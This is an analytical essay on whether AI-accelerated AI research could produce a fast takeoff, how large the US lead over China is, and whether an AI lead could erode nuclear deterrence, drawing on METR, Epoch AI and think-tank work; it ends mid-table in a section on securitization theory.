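Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the end point of the feedback loop in AI research, when an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says that it has not reached this point and that the outcome is not inevitable.

More AI research doesn't guarantee faster progress, because the easy improvements usually come first. To use invented numbers, suppose it takes twelve months to double the quality of a company's AI, and each doubling lets the company do research 1.5 times as fast. If the next doubling takes 1.2 times as much work, it arrives sooner:

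12 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 9.6 months

The doubling after that takes less than eight months. But if each doubling takes 1.8 times as much work as the last, the next one takes 14.4 months, and progress slows even though AI is doing more and more of the research.

The need to run experiments also limits how quickly AI research can advance. Researchers test most ideas by training AI systems, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so even researchers who think ten times as fast have to wait for the chips. The supply of chips is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But that growth depends on how fast construction crews and power companies can work, and AI can't yet do much to speed them up.

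Experts disagree widely about how much these limits matter. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had seen among its staff, which means making them about 40 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that researchers who worked five times as fast would be enough. A simple formula shows how much depends on who is right. Suppose that computing power stays the same and

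speed of progress = (speed of researchers)^a

If the pace of AI progress is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power a, Anthropic's estimate implies that a is about 0.19, and Redwood's guess implies about 0.43. To make progress ten times as fast, researchers would have to work about 210 times as fast if Redwood is right and about 210,000 times as fast if Anthropic is. A 210-fold speedup is conceivable with enough AI researchers, but needing a 210,000-fold speedup would make a very fast takeoff from faster research work alone almost impossible.

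### Measurements from inside Anthropic

Anthropic is the only leading company to have let outsiders study the pace of its AI development in detail. In September 2026 it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee it and where computing power goes. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, based on its own models' ratings of the work. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, put "leads" in quotation marks, and the word needs some care because people were still supervising Claude.

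The rise in Claude's share of the work from 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but it doesn't show how much faster research is going. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude may also be doing extra work that nobody would have bothered with otherwise, which would raise its share without bringing the next model any closer. A company that uses its own models as judges also has to make sure that a change in the judges isn't mistaken for a change in the work.

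METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured speed more directly by spending eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and interviewing about fifteen employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

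METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

These results fit Redwood's guess better than Anthropic's estimate. For AI to raise the pace from 1.2 to 2, researchers would have to work about three times as fast with Redwood's value of a, and about fifteen times as fast with Anthropic's. Anthropic's staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied economic models to that figure and concluded that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. An increase from there to three times is plausible, but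 fifteen would be surprising. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and all these figures are rough.

AI progress has also sped up before without depending on AI to do the research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The change came in April 2024, at about the time developers learned to train models that reason at length before answering. One speedup is not enough to show a feedback loop, because a new method can raise the pace once without starting one. To show that a loop exists, researchers would need to see the pace keep rising as AI takes over more of the work.

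Epoch AI also warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR's figures have a similar limit, since they come from well-specified tasks. Much of the work that makes a state powerful, such as judging whether an opponent is bluffing, is hard to specify or check. Choosing what to research next is also hard to check, but AI seems to be improving at it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. Its choices held up against the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

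Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment, as do Chinese officials unless their spies have seen the unredacted version. Anthropic also had money at stake. Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company invited METR in while preparing to sell its shares to the public. METR took no payment and was willing to criticize the redactions, so its estimate deserves more weight than Anthropic's.

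### What a six-month lead is worth

In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Joe Biden, put the American lead over China at about six months. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition, agreed that the United States was ahead but described the race as increasingly "neck and neck."

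How much six months matters depends on how much happens in that time:

gap at the old pace = delay × speed-up

If AI progress becomes ten times as fast, a rival six months behind will trail by as much progress as used to take five years. That is roughly the gap between the AI of late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, and the AI of late 2026. At METR's estimate of twice the old pace, a six-month lag equals one year of progress at the old pace, or about eight to eighteen months across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times.

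The gap would open over several months. Suppose the leader speeds up tenfold on January 1 and its rival does the same on reaching that level of AI six months later. The leader's advantage grows from half a year's worth of progress at the old pace to five years' worth by July 1, then stops growing because both are moving equally fast. The rival's government would therefore lose ground fastest in those first six months, when it would also know least about what was happening.

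The gap lasts only as long as the leader's AI keeps improving. If its progress hit a limit in July, a rival still improving at ten times the old pace would catch up by the end of the year. The leader would have about six months to turn five years' worth of AI progress into a lasting advantage. So if AI research eventually runs into diminishing returns, a lead that looks overwhelming halfway through a takeoff could be gone by the end.

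### Copying and chips

Rivals have kept American leads short partly by copying. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common in the industry and isn't illegal in itself. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second account seems more likely, because Chinese companies also do original research and the official's view suits a government that wants tighter controls.

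A rival would have to copy much faster during a takeoff to avoid falling further behind. If progress sped up tenfold, the rival would have to cut its delay from six months to about eighteen days to stay as close as it is now. It would also have less to copy, because distillation requires access to a model's answers, and a company that used its best AI only for its own research would not be selling those answers. Stealing the model itself would still work, which is why many plans for a fast takeoff begin with better security.

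A country that stole an advanced AI would also need enough chips to run it. If AI does the research, a country with the same AI but a tenth of the computing power can run only about a tenth as many AI researchers. China is much further behind in computing power than in the quality of its models. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI put this at about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world. The record for a single site was about 80,000 H100s in August 2024, so Horinger is a little over two years behind on this measure, while Chinese models are about six months behind.

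Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach about 141,000 H100s in early 2028, which will be less than 3% of the world record if the record keeps doubling every seven months. China has the electricity but lacks the chips, and Huawei has trouble getting the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's supply of usable memory will fall from 73 times Huawei's in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte will rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia a total advantage of around 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

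These figures make China look weaker than it is, because Chinese companies don't rely only on Chinese chips. Sullivan said that China makes about 4% as many chips as Nvidia but has an effective share closer to 40%, because of smuggling and the use of data centers abroad. He gave no calculation, according to the Crimson's account, but if he is roughly right, most of China's computing power depends on foreign chips that Washington could try to cut off. Washington could also allow more chip sales to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. The size of the American lead therefore depends partly on Washington's export policy, which Chinese leaders know a later president could change.

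### From better AI to a stronger country

A lead in AI gives a country little power until people put the AI to use. The Remote Labor Index is one of the better tests of whether AI can do useful work. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

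The US economy has shown nothing comparable. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, near the low end of the range of annual growth over the previous two years. The comparison is slightly unfair because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 after that quarter ended, but productivity growth had not picked up even though the AI of early 2026 was already far better than that of 2025.

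Part of the explanation is that someone has to check the work. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, checking an AI's attempt takes one hour, and the person does the whole job again if the attempt is bad. With a success rate of 41.3%, the average job takes

1 + 0.587 × 10 ≈ 6.9 hours

which saves nearly a third of the time. With a success rate of 2.5%, the average is 10.75 hours, so using AI is a waste of time. And if checking takes four hours, even the better AI saves almost nothing. AI can improve for years without being worth using and then become useful quite suddenly, but only in jobs where checking is cheap.

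Scientists have run into the same problem. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. When AI makes it easier to come up with ideas, testing them becomes the bottleneck. This also limits how quickly AI can add to military power, because a new missile or sensor still needs physical tests however quickly AI designs it.

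If every worker saved seven hours in a forty-hour week, output per hour would rise by about a fifth. If only one worker in twenty made that gain in a given year, national productivity would rise by about 1%, which economists would struggle to distinguish from ordinary variation. The most powerful tools also spread slowly, even among people with good reason to use them. When Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists in early 2026, 81% had tried chatbots for research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents, which write and run analyses on their own.

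The leading country in AI may not be the one that uses it most. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, people in South Korea, Australia, Israel, New Zealand and Singapore used Claude much more than the size of those countries' working-age populations would predict. These figures cover only one company's product, but they fit Ding's argument that wide use matters more than invention. Sebastian Mallaby makes a version of this argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* (2026).

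There is much less public evidence about military strength, because armed forces do not publish anything like productivity statistics for AI. Even a large advantage in conventional weapons might be of limited use against a country that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

People who expect a fast takeoff can fairly say that AI has begun to speed up its own development, that this happened within about a year, and that a delay of a given length now sets a rival back further than it used to. They can't yet show that this acceleration causes further acceleration. People who expect gradual diffusion can point out that American leads are still short and that large improvements in AI have barely affected national productivity. But the productivity figures, like the earlier evidence from hospitals and courts, don't cover what happens inside an AI company.

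### Planning for eight possible worlds

Governments have to choose policies before anyone can settle these questions. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, expects AI's effect on geopolitics to depend on its trajectory, with superintelligence arriving in three to five years if the hopes of many laboratory leaders are right. Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who used to build AI systems for the US government, turned this uncertainty into a planning method in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing to the frontier. Two possible answers to each question make eight worlds:

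| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Main advice to Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten export controls as far as possible and seek mutual restraint |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Use the lead to earn other countries' trust and slow down for safety |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and prepare for attacks that use AI |
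| 4 | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defenses and safeguards |
| 5 | No | Hard | Racing | Invest for the long term and push adoption at home and abroad |
| 6 | No | Hard | Not racing | Secure a comfortable lead and concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
| 7 | No | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad before China spreads its own |
| 8 | No | Easy | Not racing | Compete on deployment and scale, as with 5G |

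Sullivan and Feldman want officials to pick the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then check what the policy would do in the most dangerous worlds. Good policies work in several worlds or are easy to reverse. Investment in electricity, skilled people and basic research passes this test fairly easily. A crash program to build superintelligence fails it because it might waste enormous sums in World 8 and could frighten China into racing in World 2.

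The answers to the three questions depend on each other more than the table suggests. Suppose officials see a 40% chance of superintelligence, a 50% chance that catching up is hard and a 50% chance that China races. If these are unrelated, World 1 has a 10% chance. But Sullivan and Feldman think China would probably start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. If that raises the chance that China races to 90%, the chance of World 1 rises to 18%. Worlds 2 and 4, in which China isn't racing, may then be too brief to plan for.

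The framework also leaves out the speed of AI progress. Superintelligence that arrived after twenty years of steady progress would count as the same world as superintelligence that arrived in one year. It also omits how quickly American companies and armed forces could put a breakthrough to use. An official could add a question about each, but that would make 32 worlds, and few governments could prepare a serious plan for every one.

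### Signs to watch for

Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to track the pace of progress, the speed of copying and China's investment, and to update their estimates as evidence comes in. The most useful measure of the pace of progress would be a repeat of METR's study in a year. If Anthropic were then moving at four or five times its old pace without a matching increase in computing power, the case for a self-feeding loop would be much stronger. If it were still moving at about twice its old pace while AI led most of the research, diminishing returns or a shortage of chips would probably be holding it back.

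The delay between American and Chinese models should be tracked alongside the pace of AI progress, because a steady six-month delay would mean a growing gap in capability if progress were speeding up. If the delay kept shrinking while China had far fewer chips, that would be evidence for gradual diffusion, because it would show that China could keep up by copying. If leading companies stopped releasing their best models, outsiders could no longer measure the delay, which would be a bad sign for stability.

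Productivity is a less reliable guide. If AI could do 80% of freelance projects but output per hour still grew by only about 2% a year, that would be strong evidence of slow adoption, but it would not rule out a sudden breakthrough inside a laboratory. If growth rose to 5% or 6% in every major economy at once, AI would clearly be spreading faster than electricity did, but no country would necessarily have gained on the others. Rivals would have more to fear if productivity or weapons development surged only in the country with the best AI and the most chips.

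## Whether an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

A country that pulled five years ahead in AI would still face its rival's nuclear weapons. As long as China could destroy American cities after absorbing an attack, American leaders could not safely invade China or force it to give up anything it considered vital. The United States would have the same protection if China pulled ahead. A fast takeoff would therefore let one great power dominate another only if it eliminated the lagging state's secure second strike.

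People make three claims about how an AI lead would affect nuclear deterrence, and they are easy to confuse. Some think AI will end deterrence by leaving the lagging state unable to retaliate. Others think AI will weaken deterrence for a few months or years, until the lagging state adapts. Others think leaders will fear that deterrence is failing, whether or not it is. Someone who doubts that AI will end deterrence can still expect a temporary weakness or a mistaken fear to cause a crisis.

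### Strength and nerve

In a chapter for the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to change the basic logic of the nuclear age.

North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of the United States', and its economy is tiny compared with either of theirs. Before 1945, a country in that position could not have held off a determined great power without a strong ally. Today the United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea but can't invade it and remove its government without risking a nuclear attack. Despite its superiority, the United States hasn't even persuaded the Kim regime to stop developing nuclear weapons.

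Fearon takes the explanation from the economist Thomas Schelling. In a conventional war, a country has to defeat its enemy's army before it can threaten the whole population, so the size and quality of the two armies matter a great deal. A country with nuclear missiles can threaten the population without defeating the army first. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still raise that risk, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as how strong it is.

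Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made a similar argument in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice group. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over Russia on issues that Russian leaders care about enough to take nuclear risks. Its influence could remain limited even if AI made the American economy several times larger.

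The worked example of preventive war shows why this matters to a state that is falling behind. In the fast case, the declining state fought because it expected to keep only a tenth of the stake once its rival was stronger. Suppose its nuclear weapons guarantee it a larger share, f, whatever happens to the rest of the balance of power. It then prefers to wait if

0.1 + 0.9 × f > 0.5

which is true if f is at least 0.45. So if the arsenal protects about half of what the state cares about, including its territory and its government, a 40-point fall in its chances of winning a war no longer gives it a reason to attack.

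Nuclear weapons do much less to protect interests that a country would not risk destruction to defend. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans did not consider Ukraine worth a nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib think a country that won the AGI race might start more conflicts of this kind and win them. If the United States lost the race, it might be unable to resist Chinese expansion in the South China Sea but could still defend its own territory.

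Taiwan is a harder case because leaders in both Beijing and Washington might decide it was worth a considerable nuclear risk. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on the island. An AI lead could therefore tempt one side to start a war over Taiwan without reducing the other's ability to escalate.

### What a disarming strike would require

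To escape nuclear deterrence, a country would have to destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they could fire, or stop nearly every weapon they launched. Fearon thinks either approach would probably fail.

A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment, and being very good at each task is not enough. Suppose the target keeps its weapons in 200 places, and the attacker has a 99% chance of success at each one. The chance of destroying everything is

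0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

If the attacker's chance of success at each place rises to 99.9%, its chance of destroying everything rises to about 82%. That still leaves nearly one chance in five that something survives, and Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. The calculation assumes that the attacker's failures are independent, but one successful deception could save many weapons at once.

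The attacker would struggle to find out beforehand whether its true success rate was 99% or 99.9%. To be 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in a thousand would fail, engineers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure, and nobody can hold even one against another country's submarine fleet. Air traffic control is also very complicated, but its operators run it every day and can fix what goes wrong. Fearon thinks AI might improve simulations of an attack, but the military would have no good way to tell whether the new simulations were more accurate or just more misleading.

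The target would also try to make the attack fail. It could build decoys and toss a coin in private to decide where each launcher went next, and even a far more intelligent attacker could not predict the result. Many of these measures are cheap and need no advanced technology, so a country could use them even if its AI was years behind.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon draws on, makes the stronger claim, based on theoretical computer science, that no computer could combine incomplete and noisy data from many sensors (known as sensor fusion) into a picture accurate enough for a disarming strike. He also argues that the defender can make the problem harder at will by adding decoys. If he is right, even superintelligence would not help, because the computation would be too large for any machine.

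Winter-Levy is unsure about going that far, and some caution seems reasonable. Proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern its hardest cases, and computers often find good approximate answers. Better sensors might also make the attacker's problem easier. But an approximate answer could easily miss a submarine, and the defender has considerable influence over how hard the problem is.

An attacker might try to disable the networks that carry launch orders, which could be easier than finding every weapon. Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications came back. It also couldn't test its malware on the real network, because its rival might mistake the test for the start of a war. Some countries have arranged to retaliate even after losing their leaders. British submarines carry a letter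 from the prime minister, which their commanders open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to retaliate automatically.

Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a missile defense system that could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. The defender may not know where the missiles will come from, and it has at most about half an hour to tell the warheads from the decoys and destroy them. Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses.

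### Whether 90% would be enough

An attacker might accept partial success. Winter-Levy and Lalwani discuss a strike that destroys 90% of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons. If the target had 300 warheads, 30 would survive. Most academic specialists would call this a failure, because 30 warheads could still destroy many of the attacker's largest cities. These specialists think the number of surviving warheads hardly matters once they can do that much damage.

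American governments have long taken a different view, known as damage limitation. They consider losing two cities much less bad than losing twenty, so they want weapons that can reduce the number lost. Supporters also argue that a country able to limit the damage to itself can threaten escalation more credibly.

This disagreement is about how much destruction a leader would accept and for what purpose, so better technology can't settle it. It is hard to imagine a president accepting the loss of 30 cities to gain influence over Chinese trade policy. A president who believed a Chinese attack was already on its way might accept that loss, because the alternative could be losing many more.

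### The case that AI could overcome these obstacles

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd list five hard national security problems that AGI could pose, the first of which is the sudden appearance of decisive "wonder weapons." Fearon, who quotes the list, considers such weapons too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or an early attack. A government could accept that judgment and still prepare for them.

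According to Goldstein and Salib, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent AI to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib think he could be right but have doubts, because nuclear weapons are fairly simple machines that their owners have scattered widely and kept off computer networks. They conclude that winning the AGI race either won't let anyone rule the world, because deterrence will survive, or will put everyone in danger, because countries will take desperate measures to preserve deterrence.

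Fearon complains that people can answer every countermeasure by imagining a cleverer AI. If AI can do anything that physics allows, he argues, no policy is safe except destroying all AI research immediately. This is a fair criticism of how people argue about superintelligence, but it does not show that weapons able to overcome nuclear deterrence are impossible. A general in 1920 who considered only weapons that seemed plausible would probably have left out the atomic bomb.

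*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues instead that an AI lead could weaken deterrence by making military equipment cheaper for one side. In this view, disarming strikes are physically possible but have been impractical because the necessary equipment is too expensive. Military planners compare what each side has to spend to counter the other's latest weapon. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, building interceptors is a losing strategy. But much of the price of military equipment pays for design, testing, paperwork and other mental work. If AI did most of this work for only one side, that side's interceptors might cost $100,000 each, while its rival would spend ten times as much on each missile.

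Pimpale's own forecast is more modest than this example. Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. A $100,000 interceptor would have to be a hundred times cheaper. Decoys would also raise the cost of defense. If each missile carried 20 decoys that cost $10,000 each and looked real enough to need an interceptor, the missile and its decoys would cost $1.2 million. Stopping them would take 21 interceptors, which would cost $2.1 million even at $100,000 each. However, a country whose AI had made it five times richer than its rival could afford to spend that much more.

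Warnings that technology is ending mutual assured destruction predate the debate about AGI. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, two leading scholars issued one in 2006 and repeated it 17 years later. No country has attempted a disarming strike in that time, but perhaps only because none wanted a nuclear war.

### When countermeasures arrive too late

Most of Fearon's answers require the lagging state to do something, such as build decoys, isolate its networks or find another way to deliver its bombs. These things take time, and a fast takeoff might not allow enough of it. Winter-Levy thinks the critical question is whether the leader turns AI progress into a usable advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, they go through a period of vulnerability. Counting from the leader's breakthrough,

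period of vulnerability = time to notice + time to adapt − time the leader needs

Suppose the leader needs four years to build a missile defense. Its rival notices the construction after one year and takes two more to respond, so the response is ready a year before the defense.

Suppose the leader's AI becomes able to locate the rival's nuclear weapons from satellite images and intercepted signals its intelligence agencies already collect. The leader might need only six months to put this to use. The rival might not notice for two years, because nothing visible would have changed, and it would then need another two to adapt. It would be vulnerable for three and a half years, and for the first eighteen months it wouldn't know. A software breakthrough could therefore be more dangerous than a huge construction project, which the rival would be more likely to notice.

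The Cold War offers a partial precedent. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even then, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

A country with better AI would also face delays, because its armed forces would have to check the new system, rewrite their plans and prepare thousands of steps without alarming the rival. Lalwani doubts that a president would stake the country's survival on trusting an AI system to have found every Chinese nuclear weapon. The United States also refrained from attacking the Soviet Union when no other country had nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders could take some comfort from this, but they would be relying on American doubts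 and scruples for the protection their own weapons used to provide.

### A surprise in cryptography

AI had produced one national security surprise by the end of 2026. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in part of the cryptography used to secure the internet. These weaknesses had always been there. Only four months earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described attacks that affected no system in use.

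British officials confirmed that the new discovery was valid and applied to algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). They did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security." The US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to newer encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

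A rival government might worry more about how the weaknesses were found and disclosed than about the weaknesses themselves. Two private companies made a discovery that matters to national security, with no test site for a satellite to photograph, and told Washington before the public. If American officials had wanted to exploit the weaknesses in secret, Beijing might have had no warning. The National Security Agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Any country that does this could suddenly be able to read years of its rivals' messages.

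None of this shows that AI can defeat a nuclear deterrent. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the main post-quantum standards that are replacing older encryption. Neither the companies nor the agencies have said that nuclear command systems are at risk. Outsiders can't judge how practical an attack would be, because the companies are withholding their methods. An attacker who could read a rival's messages would still need a way to destroy its submarines. Fearon had suggested protecting launch orders with printed tables of random codes as well as encryption, and better mathematics would not help an attacker guess a random code.

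Replacement standards already existed, which helped, but installing them takes years. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives 2030 as the deadline for the US government to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Since two companies found the weaknesses separately, a Chinese laboratory may find them too, so any American advantage could be brief. People who expect deterrence to weaken temporarily would predict roughly this, although this case involves encryption rather than nuclear forces.

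### How deterrence could fail in a crisis

Fearon doubts that better technology would lead a government to plan a nuclear attack in peacetime. The greater danger is a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. AI could make this worse even if it didn't enable either side to disarm the other.

Suppose a leader expects to lose 100 if the enemy strikes first, 80 by striking first and suffering retaliation, and nothing if neither side strikes. If r is the chance that the enemy will otherwise strike, a pre-emptive attack looks better when

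100 × r > 80

so the leader has to be more than 80% sure that an attack is coming. Now suppose AI makes first strikes more effective, and the leader expects to lose only 40 by going first. Retaliation would still be a catastrophe, and in normal times it would still deter an attack. But the leader now prefers to strike if r is above 40%. The enemy knows this and has more reason to expect an attack, so its own estimate of r goes up too.

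The leader could make this calculation even while wrong about the technology. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than what AI can actually do. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, likewise connects beliefs about technological progress to the risks countries will take in bringing AI into their nuclear forces.

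Frightened governments might also make their arsenals harder to disarm in ways that make accidental launches more likely. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States, where the president alone can order a nuclear launch, might give more people that authority in case drones killed the president. More countries might build automatic systems like Dead Hand. Pimpale expects some to rely more on launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any bomb has landed. If such changes raised the yearly chance of an accidental launch from 0.1% to 1%, the chance over ten years would rise from about 1% to nearly 10%. Governments could make these changes years before anyone built the weapons they feared.

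A lagging state that prepared early could choose safer measures. Winter-Levy and Lalwani want governments to check their nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, bring AI experts into nuclear policy and be careful about public talk of wonder weapons. Each government would take these steps for its own forces, but in a crisis the United States would also be safer if Chinese leaders were confident that their weapons could survive an attack. Damage limitation undermines that confidence because it requires the ability to destroy as many of those weapons as possible. The better American AI became at finding them, the more useful that policy would look to Washington and the more reason Beijing would have to put its forces on a hair trigger.

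## How governments came to treat AI as strategic

In a nuclear crisis, leaders' beliefs about AI could matter more than its actual capabilities. Many of those beliefs are recent. American fears of losing an AI race to China date from about 2017, and Washington has since responded by restricting chip exports, raising military AI budgets and relaxing rules for its own companies. Two theories help explain how an industrial technology becomes a security matter. Strategic-assets theory describes when a government has good reason to step in, and securitization theory describes how people persuade it to, whether or not the reason is good.

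### When a good deserves a government's attention

Governments often call a technology strategic because it is valuable or because soldiers use it. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, think this is too broad. Infantry platoons need machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so a president has no reason to worry about the supply. Ding and Dafoe propose a formula instead:

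strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is a good's economic or military value. An externality is a benefit or cost that companies and individual armed services ignore because it falls on someone else. Nationalization is the extent to which that benefit or cost falls on one country and not on its rivals. The term does not refer to state ownership here.

Because the formula multiplies the three factors, a low score on any of them keeps the total low. To use invented scores from 0 to 1, published AI research might get 0.9 for importance and 0.9 for externality, but only 0.2 for nationalization, because foreigners can read it too:

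0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.16

The machines that make advanced chips might score 0.9 on all three, for a total of about 0.73.

Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality that can make a good strategic:

- **Cumulative:** early leaders are hard to catch. Chinese makers of aircraft engines still lag behind the top producers despite government support.
- **Infrastructure:** benefits spread across the economy, so no single firm invests enough. American railroads in the nineteenth century are an example.
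- **Dependency:** a supplier could cut the country off. Germany relied on Chile for the nitrates in its explosives until the British blockade stopped the shipments in the First World War.

The cumulative, infrastructure and dependency logics all apply to AI. Ding and Dafoe consider infrastructure the most important because they expect AI to spread as electricity did, but in 2020 they found that policymakers paid far more attention to dependency, especially on chips. Someone who expects a fast takeoff would stress the cumulative logic, since the first country to automate AI research might become impossible to catch.

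Policies that exploit one of these externalities can make another worse. American firms had about half of the world market for chipmaking machines. Washington could exploit China's dependence on those firms by stopping them from selling to China, but European and Japanese competitors could take the lost sales and use the money to catch up.

Governments also misjudge what is strategic. In the 1980s, when Americans feared Japan's technology, Washington treated the whole machine tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from several countries. These limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, which were making the United States less dependent on Japan. Military planners overlooked Avtex, an apparel company that was the only producer of a rayon fiber used in missiles and rockets. When Avtex announced in November 1988 that it was closing, officials had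 to negotiate a deal to keep it open. Ding and Dafoe don't claim that better judgments about what was strategic would have changed the outcome of the rivalry, because Japan's economic troubles in the 1990s mattered more.

### How an issue becomes a threat

Securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave securitization theory its best-known form in 1998. They look at who declares the threat, what they say is in danger, who has to be convinced and what the declaration would permit. A warning is only an attempt at securitization until its audience accepts it, and the theory is not a test of whether the threat is real.

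In the United States, companies have used the threat of Chinese competition to ask for very different things. These examples come from Transformer:

| Speaker | Audience | Warning | Request |
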